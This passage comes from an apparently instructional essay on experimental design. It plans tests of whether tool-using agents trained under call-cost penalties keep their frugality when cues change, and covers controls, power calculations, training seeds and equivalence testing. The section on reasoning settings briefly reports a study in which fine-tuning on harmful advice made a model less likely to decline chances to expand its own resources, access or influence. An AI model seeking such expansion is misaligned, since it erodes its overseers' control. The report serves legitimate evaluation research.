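| Never mentioned | The same | Nothing (a neutral sentence fills the space) |

The three penalised groups face the same charge, so any systematic difference between them comes from the text. If only the fixed-statement agents stop being frugal once the statement is removed, training with a fixed statement has made their frugality depend on it. Because every episode in these groups is charged, a developer who wants to train cost inference would add a fifth group that mixes charged and free episodes, with truthful statements about each.

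One control can't match the prompts of three groups exactly. With mixed prompts, the no-penalty agents read every kind of statement, but each kind only a third as often as the penalised group trained on it. A laboratory with enough money would train a separate control for each penalised group.

The control is essential because training without a charge can raise or lower tool use. It roughly tripled the number of tool calls made by Zeng and colleagues' mathematics model. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), ordinary reinforcement training on questions about images cut an agent's rate of tool use from around 20% to about 2% within 80 steps, while its accuracy rose.

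The experimenter also has to run all the agents the same way. Gupta and colleagues found that merging their trained add-on weights into the main model at 16-bit precision changed the results of 48 of 51 models by more than their preset tolerance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about three percentage points between servers. The experimenter should therefore alternate runs from all four groups on the same machines. Running the control twice under identical conditions is a further check, because any difference between the two sets of runs is noise.

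### The tests in order

1. **Familiar tasks with the cue.** The agents get new questions of the kind they trained on, with the fixed group's statement at the top.
2. **The same tasks without the cue.** A neutral sentence of similar length replaces the statement.
3. **Held-out tasks without the cue.** The agents answer questions about a company's internal files, using unfamiliar tools.
4. **The same held-out tasks with an untrained sign of cost.** An invoice among the files shows that the client pays $1 per call, and the brief values a correct answer at $100. These are the training terms in a new form.
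5. **Ability checks.** The experimenter tells copies of each agent to make thirty calls on the held-out tasks, then moves on to the stronger checks if success doesn't rise.

The neutral sentence is a precaution, because shortening a prompt can change an agent's spending for reasons unrelated to budgets. When Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, cut full descriptions of coding tasks down to a bare user story, the agent's costs rose by 29.7%. Removing one minor section lowered costs by only 2–5%, so deleting a budget line would probably matter little, but a replacement sentence is easy to add and removes this possible confound.

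Each run in the first four tests starts from a fresh copy of the agent, so the order doesn't matter. The ability checks come last so that they can't affect the other results and the experimenter can't adjust the earlier tests after learning which agents can benefit from thirty calls.

The table gives the invented pattern that each explanation predicts for a fixed-statement agent.

| | Familiar tasks, cue | Familiar tasks, no cue | Held-out tasks, no cue | Held-out tasks, invoice | Success when told to make thirty calls |
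|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 30 calls | 30 calls | 30 calls | 24 calls | 80% |
| Stable frugality | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Cue-conditioned economy | 10 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Cost inference | 10 | 30, or 10 if it assumes a charge | 30, or 10 if it assumes a charge | 10 | 80% |
| Incapacity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70% |

The invoice lowers the control's count too, and an agent whose thrift depends on the trained statement should cut back about as much.

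The statement in the first test is new to the never-mentioned agents, so their saving there isn't a response to a trained cue, and retained saving doesn't have its usual meaning for them. The experimenter should instead report their saving against the control in each test.

### A result that fits two explanations

Suppose that the fixed-statement agents produce these averages:

| | Fixed-statement agents | Control |
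|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, cue | 10 calls | 30 calls |
| Familiar tasks, no cue | 12 | 30 |
| Held-out tasks, no cue | 26 | 30 |
| Held-out tasks, invoice | 13 | 24 |
| Success when told to make thirty calls | 80% | 80% |

The agents' frugality is not stable, because only four of the 20 saved calls remain on the held-out tasks. An experimenter who stopped after the second test would miss this, since the retained saving there is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. Incapacity doesn't explain the saving either, because the agents make 26 calls on new tasks and benefit from 30.

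Two explanations remain for the 12 calls on familiar tasks. Research questions of the trained kind may themselves have become a cue to economise. Alternatively, the agents may expect a charge on such questions, because every one they met in training carried a charge, but expect none for company files.

The invoice result suggests that the agents trained under cost penalties can infer costs, since they cut back by 13 calls and the control by only 6. But an agent could reason correctly about an invoice and still act out of habit on familiar questions.

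An extra condition would separate the two explanations. The agents get the familiar questions again without the statement, but must first consult a price-list tool that shows a price of zero. Agents that were expecting a charge should now make about thirty calls, while agents acting from habit should stay near twelve. The control needs the same condition. If the trained agents make about twenty calls, both explanations are probably partly right.

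An agent that makes ten calls in all four tests and reaches 80% success when pushed could be stably frugal, or it could be assuming that calls are charged. The same condition helps distinguish these explanations.

### How many tasks

A four-call difference is a fifth of the original saving, and the experimenter might decide that anything smaller doesn't matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference. In simplified form it is:

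n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between two runs being compared. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

Suppose that call counts have a standard deviation of 12. If the two conditions use different tasks, V is 2 × 12² = 288, and the experimenter needs about 142 tasks in each. If both conditions use the same tasks, and the two counts for a task have a correlation of 0.6, V falls to 288 × (1 − 0.6) = 115.2, and about 57 tasks are enough. Pairing helps because some tasks need more searching than others in both conditions, and this variation cancels out when the two counts for each task are compared.

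Running each task several times makes sense when good tasks are scarce, because it reduces the number of tasks needed, although it increases the total number of runs. If half of the variance V of 115.2 is chance variation between repeated runs, running every task four times per condition lowers V to 72. The experimenter then needs 36 tasks instead of 57, but 288 runs instead of 114.

The standard deviation has to come from a pilot, because agents' resource use varies a great deal. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading models four times on each of 500 coding problems. The run that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Small early differences can compound over a long task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and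 RL Training* (2026) found that scores varied more between random seeds on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones.

The spread also depends on the average. In Smékal's data it grew almost in proportion to average cost, so agents that make ten calls will probably vary less than agents that make thirty. A standard deviation of 12 may therefore be too high for a frugal agent even if it is right for the control. The experimenter can use a test that allows unequal variances, or compare the logarithms of the counts, which measures percentage differences rather than absolute ones.

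Testing whether a saving persists takes more tasks than comparing two counts, because it uses four averages: those of the trained agent and the control, each with and without the cue. If the four counts for each task have the same spread and correlation as before, V doubles to 230.4, and detecting a four-call drop in the saving takes about 114 tasks.

Comparing success rates takes even more tasks. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 291 tasks per condition if each condition uses different tasks. If both conditions use the same tasks, the number depends on how often the outcome changes between them. If 15% of the tasks go from wrong to right with thirty calls and 5% go from right to wrong, about 150 tasks are enough.

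Individual results often change in both directions even when the average barely moves. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but on almost 18% of the problems one version was right and the other was wrong.

This experiment therefore uses 150 familiar and 150 held-out tasks. Each agent attempts every task twice in the first four tests, for 600 runs per agent.

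### Shared templates and training seeds

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the experimenter writes 30 templates, such as "Which minister signed the treaty between X and Y?", and fills each in five ways. An agent that searches heavily on one version will probably do so on the others, so the later versions add less information than new questions would. The number of tasks has to grow by a factor of

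1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of tasks per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With five tasks per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 150 tasks are then worth only 50 independent ones, which is too few even for the simple paired comparison.

Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty of a result. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the standard error (the usual measure of an average's uncertainty) was about three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument* puts each of its questions about a model's disposition in six wordings but counts the six together as one independent unit. An experimenter can likewise count all the tasks made from one template as one unit, or write a separate template for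 every task.

Testing one trained agent on thousands of tasks can establish how that agent behaves, but another agent trained the same way may behave differently because of the random seed, which sets things such as the order of the training questions. A claim about penalty training in general therefore needs several agents per group, each trained with its own seed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation by repeating the same training with only the seed changed. The results varied roughly twice as much as suggested by the usual error bars, which cover only the sampling of test questions. Lamb and colleagues' error bands also cover only test sampling. Some training methods can also give more consistent results than others. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for tool-use training, with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of final accuracy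 was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the risk of statistical errors. Suppose that agents trained in the same way differ in their average number of calls with a standard deviation of 3. Even if the experimenter could measure each agent's average perfectly, detecting a four-call difference between two groups would take about ten agents in each. With five in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six calls or more. Five agents per group would therefore be plenty to distinguish ten calls from thirty, but too few to detect a small increase in calls. With four groups of five, the experiment would require 20 training runs and 12,000 test runs before the ability checks.

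*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for measuring a speedup over repeated batches, but not for showing a two-point gain in accuracy or claiming that a method is stable. By the same reasoning, one agent can show that stable frugality is possible, but not how often the training produces it.

The experimenter should report every agent separately, because an average can hide a split between two groups of agents. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image models with five seeds that changed only the order of the data. In two of the setups, most of the models did well on unfamiliar images while one or two did much worse. If five penalty-trained agents made 10, 11, 12, 28 and 29 calls on the held-out tasks, the average would be 18, even though no agent made between 13 and 27 calls.

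### Decisions to fix in advance

An experimenter who chooses how to analyse the data after seeing it can usually find an analysis that supports the preferred conclusion. Experimenters therefore need to make several choices before the first test.

The penalty applies to tool calls, so the main measure should be the number of calls executed, counting each call in a batch separately. The experiment should also report token use and monetary cost, since one can fall while the other rises. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the lost information. In Smékal's runs, the agent's own writing made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

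The main count should include failed episodes. Bai and colleagues found that models generally use more tokens on problems that all of them fail than on problems that all of them solve. Suppose the control agent makes 28 calls when it succeeds and 38 when it fails, for an average of 30 at an 80% success rate, and the trained agent always makes ten. The trained agent then saves an average of 20 calls over all episodes, but only 18 if failures are dropped. Dropping failures would also mean comparing the agents on different sets of questions, because they fail on different ones. The experimenter can repeat a run if a server crashes, but should keep any run that reaches the 200-call maximum, count it as 200, and report separately how often this happens.

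Many models can answer with or without reasoning first, and this setting can determine whether a test detects an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument* used one set of questions to measure whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources, access or influence. A model fine-tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave the restrained answer less often than the same model fine-tuned on correct advice. The difference was about 1 percentage point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. Penalty training is a different treatment, but an agent's frugality could depend on the setting in a similar way, and testing with reasoning both on and off would show whether it does.

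Setting the smallest difference that matters at four calls is a judgement about what the result is for. If success rises evenly between ten and thirty calls, four more calls raise it by about two percentage points. A developer who could tolerate losing half of the saving might set the difference at ten calls instead, and would need far fewer tasks.

This last choice matters most when the experimenter hopes to show that thrift persists. An experimenter can show that any difference is too small to matter, but no test can prove that it is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show that thrift persists, because a small enough experiment will find no significant difference between almost any two conditions.

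The standard method is an *equivalence test*. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the loss of saving and concludes that the saving persists if the whole interval lies between −4 and 4 calls. An interval from −1 to 3 would meet that standard. An interval from −2 to 9 would fail it, even though an ordinary test would show no significant difference because the interval includes zero. An interval from 1 to 3 would indicate a real loss of saving that is too small to matter.

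Equivalence takes slightly more tasks than detection. For 80% power, the calculation in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience study, corresponds to replacing 1.96 + 0.84 with 1.64 + 1.28. Comparing two counts then takes about 155 tasks per condition if the conditions use different tasks, or 62 if they use the same ones. Comparing savings takes about 124, so the 150 tasks are enough. Singh's planning formula keeps the 0.84, which gives about 60% power when the true difference is zero. These task counts all assume no true difference, and as Singh points out, the number required grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. To support a claim about the training method, the interval must also reflect the variation between seeds.

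Published studies often do not declare a margin in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none had declared a numerical one. A margin chosen afterwards supports a weaker conclusion, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such margins as bounds on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. Without a margin set in advance, an experimenter who finds an interval from −2 to 9 calls can report that the data are inconsistent with a loss of more than nine calls, but not that a loss of nine calls is negligible.

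Gupta and colleagues' study of misleading hints shows how to keep a record of such decisions. They wrote each prediction and its scoring rule in an append-only file, reported the predictions that failed, and labelled every unplanned analysis as exploratory. In this experiment, the zero-price condition for familiar tasks would need that label if the experimenter added the condition only after seeing the ambiguous result. To avoid this, the experimenter could plan in advance to run the condition whenever results on familiar and held-out tasks disagree.
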